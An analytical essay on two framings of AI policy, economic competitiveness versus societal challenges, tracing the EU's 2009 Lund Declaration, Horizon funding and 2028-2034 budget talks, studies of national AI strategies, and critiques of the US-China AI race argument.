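# Global race or societal challenges: two framings of AI policy and the EU's 2009 Lund Declaration

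## Policy frames and the Lund Declaration of 2009

Governments make policy for artificial intelligence by spending public money on it and by writing rules about who may build or use it. Official strategies mostly give one of two purposes for the money and the rules. One is to make a country more prosperous and powerful relative to others, or at least stop it from falling behind. The other is to help with public problems such as disease, energy supply and climate change. European governments had argued over both purposes in research policy for years before anyone wrote a national AI strategy. The second became central to EU research policy through the Lund Declaration, a short text which a conference in southern Sweden adopted in July 2009.

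Political scientists call such answers policy frames, which are descriptions of a situation that include both what is wrong and what someone should do about it. The idea comes from Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who wrote that a frame offers "guideposts for knowing, analysing, persuading, and acting", so people use frames to win arguments as well as to think. In *Broadening Aims and Building Support in Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, Ulnicane (2015) applied the idea to EU research policy, some years before she turned to AI strategies.

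The competitiveness frame holds that technology policy exists to raise national growth, productivity and standing against other economies. If a country has few AI companies, the shortage is the problem in this frame, and subsidies for start-ups are an obvious remedy. The race frame is a stronger version in which countries compete for a lead and those behind lose, so the remedy also has to come fast. The societal challenges frame directs technology policy at public problems. An official using it would start from a problem such as long waits for a cancer diagnosis, and might not care whether the software that shortens them comes from a domestic firm.

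New policy frames rarely replace old ones. Ulnicane describes how governments began with science policy in the 1940s (basic research, academic freedom), then added technology policy in the 1970s (industrial competition, national prestige) and innovation policy in the 1990s (links between universities, firms and the state), absorbing earlier ideas at each step. Adding a new frame while keeping the old one is called layering. For example, support for research that scientists choose for themselves, an idea from the 1940s, returned in 2007 with the European Research Council, as part of a policy that until then had mostly been about growth.

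The problems in the societal challenges frame tend to be hard to define and solve. Kaldewey (2017), in *The Grand Challenges Discourse*, draws on a 1973 article in which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A mathematician can tell when she has solved a tame problem, but a wicked problem has no agreed definition or final solution, because facts are uncertain and values conflict. Planners can only keep re-solving it until time, money or patience runs out. With ageing, for example, a finance minister may see a pensions shortfall where a hospital director sees a shortage of nurses, and research money would go to different places depending on which description was used. Kaldewey counts demographic change, climate change and energy security, all of which are in the Lund Declaration, as obviously wicked.

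### From Lisbon to Lund

At the start of the century, EU research policy was framed almost entirely in terms of competitiveness. In January 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, launched the European Research Area, a project to join up national research systems. As Ulnicane recounts, officials argued for it with figures on how far Europe trailed the United States and Japan in research spending, industrial researchers and high-tech trade. Two months later, EU leaders met in Lisbon and set a ten-year goal "to become the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world". The Lisbon Strategy also mentioned jobs and social cohesion, but its benchmark was other economies. In 2002 leaders added a target of spending 3% of GDP on research and development, again with the American and Japanese figures in mind. A mid-term review in 2005 found limited progress.

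The broadening began in 2007 with a Green Paper, which the Commission issues to open a public consultation. The Commission was still worried about competitors and mentioned the scientific rise of China and India. But it now also wrote that research should support sustainable development in fields such as health, energy and climate change, and that European countries should identify major societal challenges together. A year later an expert group recommended building the European Research Area around "Grand Challenges", large public problems that would set priorities for research. One of the group's reasons was that such challenges would "capture public and political imagination" and inspire younger people.

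Research budgets depend on public support, so that motive need not be cynical, but it helps to explain the timing. In *Grand societal global challenges*, a summary of her 2016 article on the concept, Ulnicane dates its popularity to 2003, when Bill Gates announced a programme of that name for diseases of the developing world. She adds that it gained ground during the economic crisis, when science needed to look like a source of future growth and wellbeing. Gates credited the idea to the mathematician David Hilbert, who listed 23 unsolved problems in 1900. Kaldewey points out that Hilbert never used the word "challenge", and traces the language of societal challenges to sport and competition.

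The Lund conference took place under Sweden's presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. According to *Swedish Presidency*, a report from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, about 350 researchers, policymakers and representatives of industry and funding bodies attended. After two days of discussion, they handed their declaration to the Swedish research minister, Tobias Krantz, on 9 July. The declaration was not binding, and the participants could only call on the Council and the European Parliament to take the process forward with the Commission.

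### The text of the Declaration

The *Lund Declaration* (2009) is about two pages long. It lists the challenges of climate change; growing scarcity of food, water and energy; an ageing population; threats to health, including pandemics; and security. Above these it places the task of making Europe an "eco-efficient economy". It does not mention AI, nor does it treat any other single technology as a goal in itself.

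The participants' main demand was that the EU move beyond "rigid thematic approaches" to research funding, by which they meant programmes organised by field. Krantz complained at the conference of an "overly bureaucratic" programme with a "technical thematic structure". The Declaration calls instead for "broad areas of issue-oriented research". For example, under a thematic programme a computer scientist applies to the computing budget and has to show that the work advances computing. Under a challenge-based programme, she might apply to a budget for ageing, alongside doctors and sociologists, and have to show that the work would help older people.

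The participants wanted the European institutions, business, public services, NGOs and researchers to decide what counts as a challenge, in discussion with international partners. The Commission and member states would then agree on a division of labour after a broad consultation. The declaration contains no rule for resolving disagreement among these groups, which is to be expected with wicked problems.

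The Declaration also calls for measures beyond research funding. Supply-side measures, such as grants, laboratories and training, pay for the production of knowledge, while demand-side measures create customers for the results. The participants wanted more demand-side measures, including public procurement and "lead market initiatives", which help a new product find its first large market in Europe. For example, a city might commit to buying low-emission buses before they are cheap. Such measures are important if the aim is to cut emissions, because an invention can't do that unless someone buys it.

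The Declaration also shares some aims with the race framing. The participants wrote that meeting the challenges requires, among other things, "taking a global lead in the development of enabling technologies", and they named information technology, biotechnology, materials and nanotechnologies. They called meeting the challenges "a prerequisite for continued economic growth". Krantz said that research on climate change, water shortage, poverty and disease would "help improve Europe's competitive advantage".

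*The Lund Declaration; addendum* (2009), dated five days after the handover, is blunter. It proposes a "European champions league of university research" and justifies higher research spending partly by "rapidly increasing global competition". It also identifies other parts of the EU budget, notably the common agricultural policy, which subsidises farming, as a source of the extra money.

Lund differs from Lisbon in its goal. At Lisbon the goal was to be ahead, whereas the Declaration lists a global lead in technology among the means of solving problems that other countries share and could help to solve. Readers in Washington or Beijing might not find this very reassuring, since a European lead in information technology is the same lead whatever the reason for it. But the difference matters to the people who award grants, because it changes which projects they should prefer.

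### The money after Lund

Ulnicane credits the Declaration with a key role in the preparation of Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014 to 2020. The programme had three priorities: excellent science, industrial leadership and societal challenges. Societal challenges received the most, approximately €30 billion of an initially planned total of almost €80 billion. The EU split that money among seven areas:

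- health, demographic change and wellbeing
- food, farming, forestry, marine research and the bioeconomy
- secure, clean and efficient energy
- transport
- climate, environment and raw materials
- inclusive, innovative and reflective societies
- security

The societal challenges frame was much more than rhetoric, since it had its own priority in Horizon 2020. Competitiveness kept a separate priority, which makes the programme a textbook case of layering. Ulnicane asked whether Grand Challenges were a passing fashion or a new paradigm, and suggested checking whether governments had discontinued any old policies. Horizon 2020's structure suggests that they had mostly added to them. In her 2015 article, she also criticised the lack of attention to how scientific freedom, social relevance and competitiveness fit together in EU policy.

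Progress was slower outside the EU's own budget. A follow-up text, *The Lund Declaration 2015* (2015), set four priorities: alignment of national and European efforts, frontier research, global cooperation, and greater impact on the challenges. Its signatories acknowledged "important steps" since 2009 but conceded that Europe still spent its resources for societal challenges "sub-optimally", that many countries did not give challenge-based research high priority, and that the public sector made too little use of demand-side measures. The last admission is serious because much of the 2009 text depended on those measures.

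The EU's limited funds are part of the explanation. The European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) puts the programme's budget at €75.6 billion, only about 10% of public research and development spending in the EU. It describes the programme's core mission as driving growth and creating jobs, with societal challenges as one of three emphases. Over €13 billion went to projects relevant to emerging digital technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Climate spending reached 32% of the budget, short of the 35% target.

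The Commission was judging its own programme, Horizon 2020, so its admissions are more informative than its praise. It estimated that the programme would add €429 billion to EU GDP between 2014 and 2040, although different models disagree about how long the gains last. As evidence of societal benefit, it reported that a tenth of the scientific publications cited by the UN's climate panel came from Horizon 2020 and its predecessor. But officials conceded that their monitoring of societal effects had been too narrow and their indicators weak, so anyone defending the programme to a finance ministry would naturally cite the GDP estimate.

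Horizon Europe, the current programme, has a budget of €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026). Its second pillar, "Global Challenges and European Industrial Competitiveness", combines the two frames, and its six clusters include health and climate as well as "digital, industry and space". In April 2025 the Commission published a communication on the programme with the subtitle "Research and Innovation at the heart of competitiveness", which the participants at Lund would probably not have chosen. The subtitle is weak evidence of a change in policy, and the accompanying staff document, the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), still has a long chapter on societal impacts.

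### The 2028–2034 budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed an EU budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. It included €175 billion for the next research programme, which keeps the name Horizon Europe, and €234.3 billion for a new European Competitiveness Fund. The Fund would pool 14 existing funding instruments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026).

Parliament's industry and research committee wants more money for both. On 10 November 2026 it voted for €264.35 billion for the Fund and €200 billion for Horizon Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). It also backed a structure of four areas, one of which is "competitiveness and society". Public problems had their own priority in Horizon 2020 but now share one with competitiveness.

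The arguments for the money have shifted in the same direction. The committee's lead negotiator, Christian Ehler, defended the €200 billion by citing the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Universities want the same sum. The Guild's *Resilience must be built before crisis hits* (2026), by the presidents of a group of research universities, opens with Europe's "competitiveness, resilience and democratic strength" and mentions "common societal challenges" a paragraph later. EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026) reports on a joint event held by seven university associations. The associations also asked the EU to preserve Horizon Europe's autonomy from the Competitiveness Fund, which suggests they think that autonomy is at risk.

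National governments, by contrast, have moved towards a lower total. In June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, suggested just under €168 billion for Horizon Europe, according to News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026). On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed an overall budget of €1.78 trillion. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that this would cut the Commission's figure for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%. Competitiveness funding would still be 120% higher than in the 2021–2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026).

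The leaders met on 26 November and broke up early the next morning without a deal. Germany and Finland wanted to prioritise competitiveness and defence, and France's president called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake". A group of 17 countries, including Italy, Poland and Spain, defended regional funds and farm subsidies. The Lund addendum had proposed taking money from farm subsidies in 2009. In these talks, competitiveness spending is therefore competing mainly with agriculture and regional aid. Health and climate research hardly feature in the leaders' reported positions.

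As of early December 2026, neither Horizon Europe's next budget nor the Competitiveness Fund's is settled. Parliament cannot start negotiating on the research programme until member states adopt their own mandate, including overall funding levels. EU leaders will discuss the budget again on 17 and 18 December (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*, 2026). If they again fail to agree, analysts cited by Zhu and colleagues expect France's presidential election to delay the talks until the second half of 2027, a few months before the new programmes should begin.

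## What Ulnicane found in 49 AI policy documents

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 to see what purposes were given for developing and using AI. Many of the first AI strategies contained promises of both growth and solutions to the world's problems. The people writing them did not have to choose between purposes, unlike EU budget negotiators, for whom a euro for one fund is a euro less for another.

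Ulnicane took the documents from a dataset that she and her colleagues had built for an earlier article. Governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks had published them, mainly in the EU and the United States. She included only stand-alone documents that dealt with AI policy as a whole, which excluded most ethics guidelines. The collection includes White House reports, Germany's national strategy, a paper by the consultancy Accenture and a list of principles from a global trade union federation. Britain is heavily represented, and a single parliamentary group accounts for five of the 49 documents.

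Ulnicane looked for what the documents had in common and what they left out. This method can show that an idea was in circulation, but not whether consultancies held it more strongly than trade unions did.

### The two frames

Ulnicane compared the documents with two "stylised" frames, meaning that she simplified each one on purpose. She set them out most compactly in a later chapter, "The politics of purpose", for *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024), edited by Ponce Del Castillo. Her comparison has three rows:

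| | Competitiveness frame | Societal challenges frame |
|---|---|---|
| Why develop technology? | To make the national economy more competitive | To tackle societal challenges and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| What is technology development worldwide? | A zero-sum game | A positive-sum game |
| What effects does technology have? | Always good | Sometimes good, sometimes bad |

The Sustainable Development Goals are UN members' agreed targets on matters such as poverty, health and climate. The second row is about other countries' progress. If a Chinese laboratory develops better software for reading X-rays, that is a loss for Europe in the competitiveness frame, but in the societal challenges frame it may benefit European patients. The difference in the third row affects attitudes to regulation, since someone who thinks technology always does good has little reason to want rules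 that slow it down.

The competitiveness column combines growth with the wish to be ahead of other countries. Only the wish to be ahead is zero-sum, because a country can use AI to raise its productivity while its neighbours do the same. Ulnicane treats growth and competitiveness as one frame, so a growth forecast is evidence for that frame even if the forecaster never mentions a rival.

### Growth and the fear of falling behind

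The competitiveness frame was easy to find. The White House wrote in 2016 that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035 in the countries analysed. A British report included an estimate that AI would add £140 billion to the UK economy by 2034 and raise labour productivity by 25%. The documents gave these precise figures while experts were still struggling to define AI.

The documents contained warnings as well as forecasts. In 2018 the European Commission noted that the EU was behind Asia and North America in private investment in AI, and wrote that "European industry cannot miss the train". It added that without more effort, the EU risked a brain drain and "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". The remedies were familiar, such as public money for research and more skilled workers.

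Most authors who discussed regulation in this context treated it as a possible burden on industry. Ulnicane points out that the Commission was the main exception, because it presented Europe's ethical and legal framework as an advantage in global competition. This argument still falls within the competitiveness frame, since it justifies rules by saying they would help Europe compete, and would no longer justify them if they did not.

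### AI as the answer to societal challenges

The same authors often promised that AI would help with public problems. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, expected AI to "be central to the achievement of the Sustainable Development Goals". The Commission wrote that AI "is helping us to solve some of the world's biggest challenges", and gave chronic disease, traffic deaths, climate change and cybersecurity as examples.

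Ulnicane objects that such statements present AI as a technological fix, meaning a technical answer to a problem that also needs political or social change. Climate change and global health are wicked problems, and technology may not be the main part of any response to them. For example, software can forecast electricity demand so that a grid wastes less power, but it can't settle who should bear the cost of closing a coal mine. She found a more cautious tone in a few places, including work by the engineers' association IEEE and the French report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, which both recommended studying AI's weaknesses for these goals as well as its strengths.

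The documents fit Ulnicane's table less well than one might expect. The societal challenges frame is supposed to allow for harm from technology. Many of the documents discuss safety, privacy and accountability, but their passages on disease or climate mostly present AI as if it could only help. They combine the goals of the societal challenges frame with the faith in technology found in the competitiveness frame.

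### The missing controversy

Rein and Schön associated policy frames with public controversies in which each side competes for attention and money. Ulnicane set out to study such a controversy but reported "no open controversy". The two frames appear next to each other. For example, a White House research plan states in one sentence that advances in AI are "providing many positive benefits to society and are increasing US national competitiveness". The Commission's warning about the train and its hopes for the world's biggest challenges also come from the same 2018 communication.

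This is another example of layering, as in Horizon 2020. Ulnicane found no discussion of whether the two aims are compatible, including whether a focus on growth would lead governments to neglect societal challenges and what they would have to give up to pursue both. Villani's report called for a "paradigm shift" towards more energy-efficient growth, but gave little detail about what that would involve.

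Her evidence on this point is convincing as a description of the documents, but it is much weaker evidence that governments faced no conflict. A strategy is easy to write and can give every ministry its own paragraph, so disagreement is more likely to surface when someone divides up a budget. The aims also don't always conflict. Software that detects cancer early could help patients at home and earn money abroad. The conflict is greater when the people who have a disease are too poor to pay for treatment.

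Ulnicane also disagrees with scholars who describe the rise of societal challenges as a "normative turn", or a turn towards values, in technology policy. The phrase implies that the older policy was neutral, but putting growth, efficiency and productivity first is also a choice about values. This seems right, and if so, an official who wants to spend AI money on growth has to justify that aim, just as a colleague who prefers public health does.

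### How the study relates to Lund and to the race

Ulnicane's 2022 article never mentions the Lund Declaration. The link is her 2015 and 2016 work on Grand Challenges, and the 2022 article cites the 2016 piece when it introduces the societal challenges frame. Horizon 2020 also helped to pay for the study. The article shows that early AI policy contained an idea that Lund had helped to establish in EU research policy. It doesn't show that the idea came into AI strategies from Lund, and the UN's goals are at least as likely a source.

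Ulnicane's 2022 article contrasts competitiveness with societal challenges and mentions a "new space race" only in passing, citing another of her articles. Her chapter in Ponce Del Castillo's book has "a global race" in its title and draws on later texts, including a 2019 US executive order on American leadership in AI. Her study of the 49 documents therefore does not show that early AI policy was mainly about a race.

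### What later studies counted

Ulnicane quotes the documents but doesn't count how many contain each frame, so a reader can't tell whether the Sustainable Development Goals appear in ten of them or 40. The documents also predate generative AI, and they show what people wrote rather than what governments funded or enacted. She recommended that later researchers study other regions and how governments follow up their rhetoric. Several have since added numbers or countries, but they too mostly study strategy documents.

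Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, coded national strategies for twelve objectives. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies and social welfare in 55%, so at least half contained both. This gives a rough number for Ulnicane's finding that the two frames appear side by side. Scientific leadership appeared in 90% and national security in 45%. Environmental sustainability was also one of the twelve objectives, but the breakdown gives no percentage for it, although politicians often cite climate change as a reason to develop AI.

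The sample is small and inconsistently described, which is reason for caution. Azin and Zandhessami say they studied "15-20" strategies from 2017 to 2025, but they list 20 countries and no strategy later than 2021. With 20 strategies, 95% is 19 and 55% is 11. They also report that objectives became more balanced in 2021–2025, but if their list is complete, that finding is based on a handful of documents, all from 2021.

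In August 2026, Faveri and Bhasin published a larger comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories, found 95, and coded the 74 they could obtain in English. Of these, 23 date from 2023 or later, so the evidence now covers generative AI. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59 strategies, building national capacity in 61, and human rights in 23. National security was a goal in only 15, perhaps because governments put their military plans in separate documents.

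The figure of 59 out of 74 supports the race frame less strongly than it appears to, because "leader" is a broad category in this study. It covers regional ambitions, such as Kenya's wish to be Africa's leading AI hub, and its sub-categories include sustainability and international cooperation. The codebook also has the goals "remain competitive" and "benefit people and society", which are close to Ulnicane's two frames, but Faveri and Bhasin give no totals for them in their text. They report that African strategies closely follow the African Union's priorities, which include both growth and solving societal challenges, so the combination is not limited to Europe and the United States.

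Ethical language was widespread in both studies' samples but often lacked substance. Azin and Zandhessami found that 85% of strategies listed responsible AI as an objective, frequently with little detail. In Faveri and Bhasin's sample, 68 of 74 strategies included ethical use as a principle, but fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity, and fewer than 35 included diversity and inclusion.

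In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) use emotion to explain why policy authors put the two frames together. They analysed 22 strategies published between September 2017 and February 2020 by 21 countries of the European Economic Area, which includes Norway and Iceland as well as the EU. They repeatedly found fear, which makes action seem urgent, alongside hope, which makes it seem worthwhile. Belgium's strategy opens with "exciting times" in which technology can free people for family and creativity, then warns that "we are at risk of falling behind".

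The explanation is plausible, although fear and hope don't correspond neatly to the two frames, since the strategies also contain fears of unemployment and biased software. It also has some support from the people involved. One researcher sat in on three committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed policy experts who had worked on several. One adviser described the purpose as "creating something like a political mandate for action". Trade-offs might be so rare in these texts because a mandate is easier to get before anyone has said who will lose money.

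### Do frames change what people do?

Neither Ulnicane nor Bucher and colleagues measured how readers felt or what they did next, which would take an experiment. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe one they ran on American state legislators in late 2021. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 legislative offices to invite them to a webinar on AI.

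They assigned six versions of the email at random. Each version emphasised either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI, and contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

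*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background-only emails. The choice of frame made no detectable difference. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party, according to Schiff and Schiff. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more.

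This is good evidence against the idea that politicians pay attention to AI only when someone mentions China. It doesn't directly test Ulnicane's two frames, because the ethical emails were about harm done by AI, whereas the societal challenges frame is about problems that AI might help to solve. A click also doesn't show how a legislator would vote. State legislators don't run foreign policy, so members of Congress might respond more strongly to a story about China.

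In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in the national American debate about AI. He found that the public influenced policymakers only when it used the economic frame. His study is observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the email experiment, but it suggests that frames that attract equal interest in a webinar may not have equal influence on policymakers.

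*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 report by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes a survey experiment that tested different messages about a US–China arms race in AI on the public. It concludes that communicating the dangers of such a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs", which Ulnicane found the strategies failed to do.

More recent surveys support the same conclusion, although they measure preferences rather than the effects of frames. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers in seven countries asked people to judge possible AI rules with randomly varied features. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, the American public broadly shares the White House's view that the country is in a race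 for AI dominance. Yet most voters in an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The questions probably account for much of the difference. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, while Change Research made them choose between leadership and safety.

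## The race frame and the governance it supports

Change Research made voters choose between stricter rules and staying ahead of China. American officials often present the same choice, and many choose staying ahead. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 and titled "Winning the Race", declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and promised to remove regulatory barriers and "red tape". Arbel and Tokson (2026) collected similar statements from Congress and the industry in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the national security site Lawfare. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules.

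The argument behind such statements goes roughly like this:

1. Rival countries are racing to build more powerful AI.
2. Falling behind them would be very costly.
3. Rules slow development down.
4. Governments should therefore have few rules.

### What a lead is worth

People who talk about an AI race may mean only that countries compete in AI markets, as they do in cars or medicines. They may mean that a lead is worth having, because the leader's companies earn more and its government has more say over technical standards. Or they may mean that a lead is decisive for security, so that whoever gets far enough ahead can dominate the rest.

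*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses "race" only for a contest over decisive power. It points out that a race needs an end, so nobody talks about a GDP race. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task.

The distinction matters because only a decisive lead, not ordinary competition, could plausibly justify giving up the usual weighing of each rule's costs and benefits. Governments regulate cars and medicines even though the companies that make them compete with foreign ones. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is "worth having" in the same way as a lead in those industries, and they would pursue it with power stations and chip factories while still weighing the costs and benefits of each rule.

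Some economists doubt that countries compete even in markets. Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994) is the best-known version of this critique. He wrote it after Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, gave a speech on European unemployment. Countries, unlike companies, don't go out of business when they can't compete, and their living standards depend mainly on their own productivity. If AI made French workers 2% more productive, French incomes would rise by roughly that much whether German productivity rose by 1% or 3%. Krugman also thought the obsession with competitiveness was dangerous because it distorts domestic policy and threatens the international economic system.

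The American think tank ITIF (2011) replied that refusing to believe you are in a race is "a sure sign that you're going to lose". It pointed to lost manufacturing jobs and to its own ranking, which put the United States last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over a decade. The job losses were real, but a ranking of improvement can't show that one country's progress harmed another. A later article on Krugman's critique, *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as he assumed, and that its link to protectionism was weaker than he thought.

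Krugman seems right that one country's growth is not generally another's loss. But his argument is about living standards. Countries also compete militarily, and a country can become richer and less safe at the same time. His critique is therefore a good answer to the growth forecasts in AI strategies, but it doesn't address fears of a Chinese military breakthrough.

### The best case for racing

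That fear is strongest among people who expect AI to take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out their reasoning. Once AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the best systems also improves them fastest, so a small gap grows. The leader then turns its advantage into weapons, such as drone swarms, better missile defences, or cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating. Eventually it could disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. The best-known statement of this view is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

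Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, while one with a rival just behind could not. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clearly winning. China would accept limits on dangerous AI and receive a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also hoped in 2024 that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Some extra risk along the way may look acceptable if the alternative is a dictatorship with power no one could challenge.

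There are other reasons to hurry. Faster progress could bring medical cures and economic growth sooner. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, so a slowdown could delay their work too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) also considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI. If so, that might be a reason to get through it quickly.

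Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several conditions. The United States would have to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, without provoking China into a preventive attack. It would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power, keep control of the technology, and care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it. Governments that oppose safety rules because every month counts would find it hard to give up months for safety later.

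### Is China racing for the same prize?

The argument for racing also depends on there being a rival. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke contend that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and instead want companies and public services to adopt AI so that the economy can move away from low-cost exports. They found no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

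Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore". The government has also made no concerted effort to concentrate computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. The article also describes how American companies have used the supposed race to win contracts and resist regulation. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims about China, though those claims could still be true.

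Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. In 2017 it announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reports that the Chinese military has been moving towards "intelligentized warfare". Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

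China is competing, but probably not for AGI, which is what worries Aschenbrenner. American policymakers can't count on this lasting, since a government that ignores AGI today could pursue it next year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that American behaviour is one of the things that could prompt that change. Officials in Beijing would have more reason to race for AGI if Washington announced a race for dominance.

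### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson objected to the White House's comparison of AI with the space race because competition in AI has no obvious end like the Moon landing. They also argue that a leader's progress speeds up its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese developers that involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

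Some technological leads last for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines as examples. They argue that those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, whereas AI methods spread through papers, software and people who change jobs. This argument is convincing for AI models but less so for the chips and data centres that run them.

Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that AGI is the finish line, because self-improving systems would get far ahead before anyone could copy them. Arbel and Tokson doubt that improvement would compound for long, since hardware and electricity would limit it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might need to be many steps ahead to overwhelm a rival. They also note that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models.

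Much therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months can become decisive before a rival catches up by copying or theft. Nobody has observed the runaway improvement that would settle this, although Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI in writing AI software may be an early stage of it. The lack of a finish line is a strong objection to racing for market share, but it makes a decisive lead less likely without ruling one out.

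### Do rules make a country slower or less safe?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, takes national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He says the policy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three assumptions: that technological leads last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that a country that drops its safeguards ends up safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

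His case that rules do little harm to innovation is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies find well-designed ones useful. But he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where the effects on competitiveness are generally small. A car maker can fit a cleaner engine and still launch the car, but some proposed AI rules would deliberately slow development by making companies wait before they train or use a model.

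Abiri is more persuasive about security. He argues that without safeguards, hostile states and terrorists get the same capabilities, including help with biological weapons. If a country builds a better model but fails to protect it, its rivals benefit from the investment too. Someone who believes in the race should therefore want strict rules on cybersecurity, and probably on who can use the most dangerous systems. A supporter of deregulation could accept those rules and reject the rest, but would then be arguing about which rules a country needs rather than concluding that it needs few.

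### A two-country example

Ulnicane has objected to talk of a new space race because she argues that it treats technology as a zero-sum game, pressures governments to regulate less, and favours high technology over social issues. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, also rejects zero-sum talk, but she recommends the space race as a model of how diplomacy can bring rivals under common rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

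A supporter of the race argument would agree that it leads to less regulation and count that in its favour. The complaint about zero-sum thinking looks more damaging, since both countries could clearly benefit from AI. But it doesn't defeat the argument, as a small example shows. Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to rush, and that higher numbers are better:

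| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This game is not zero-sum, because the total is 6 if both are careful and only 4 if both rush. But A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B is careful, and 2 rather than 1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders in this position could understand that cooperation would benefit everyone and still rush.

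If the reward for rushing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, A does best by being careful when B is careful, since 3 is more than 2.5. Mutual care is now stable, but so is mutual rushing, because a country that is careful alone still gets only 1. This is a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition is like this. With these numbers, A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

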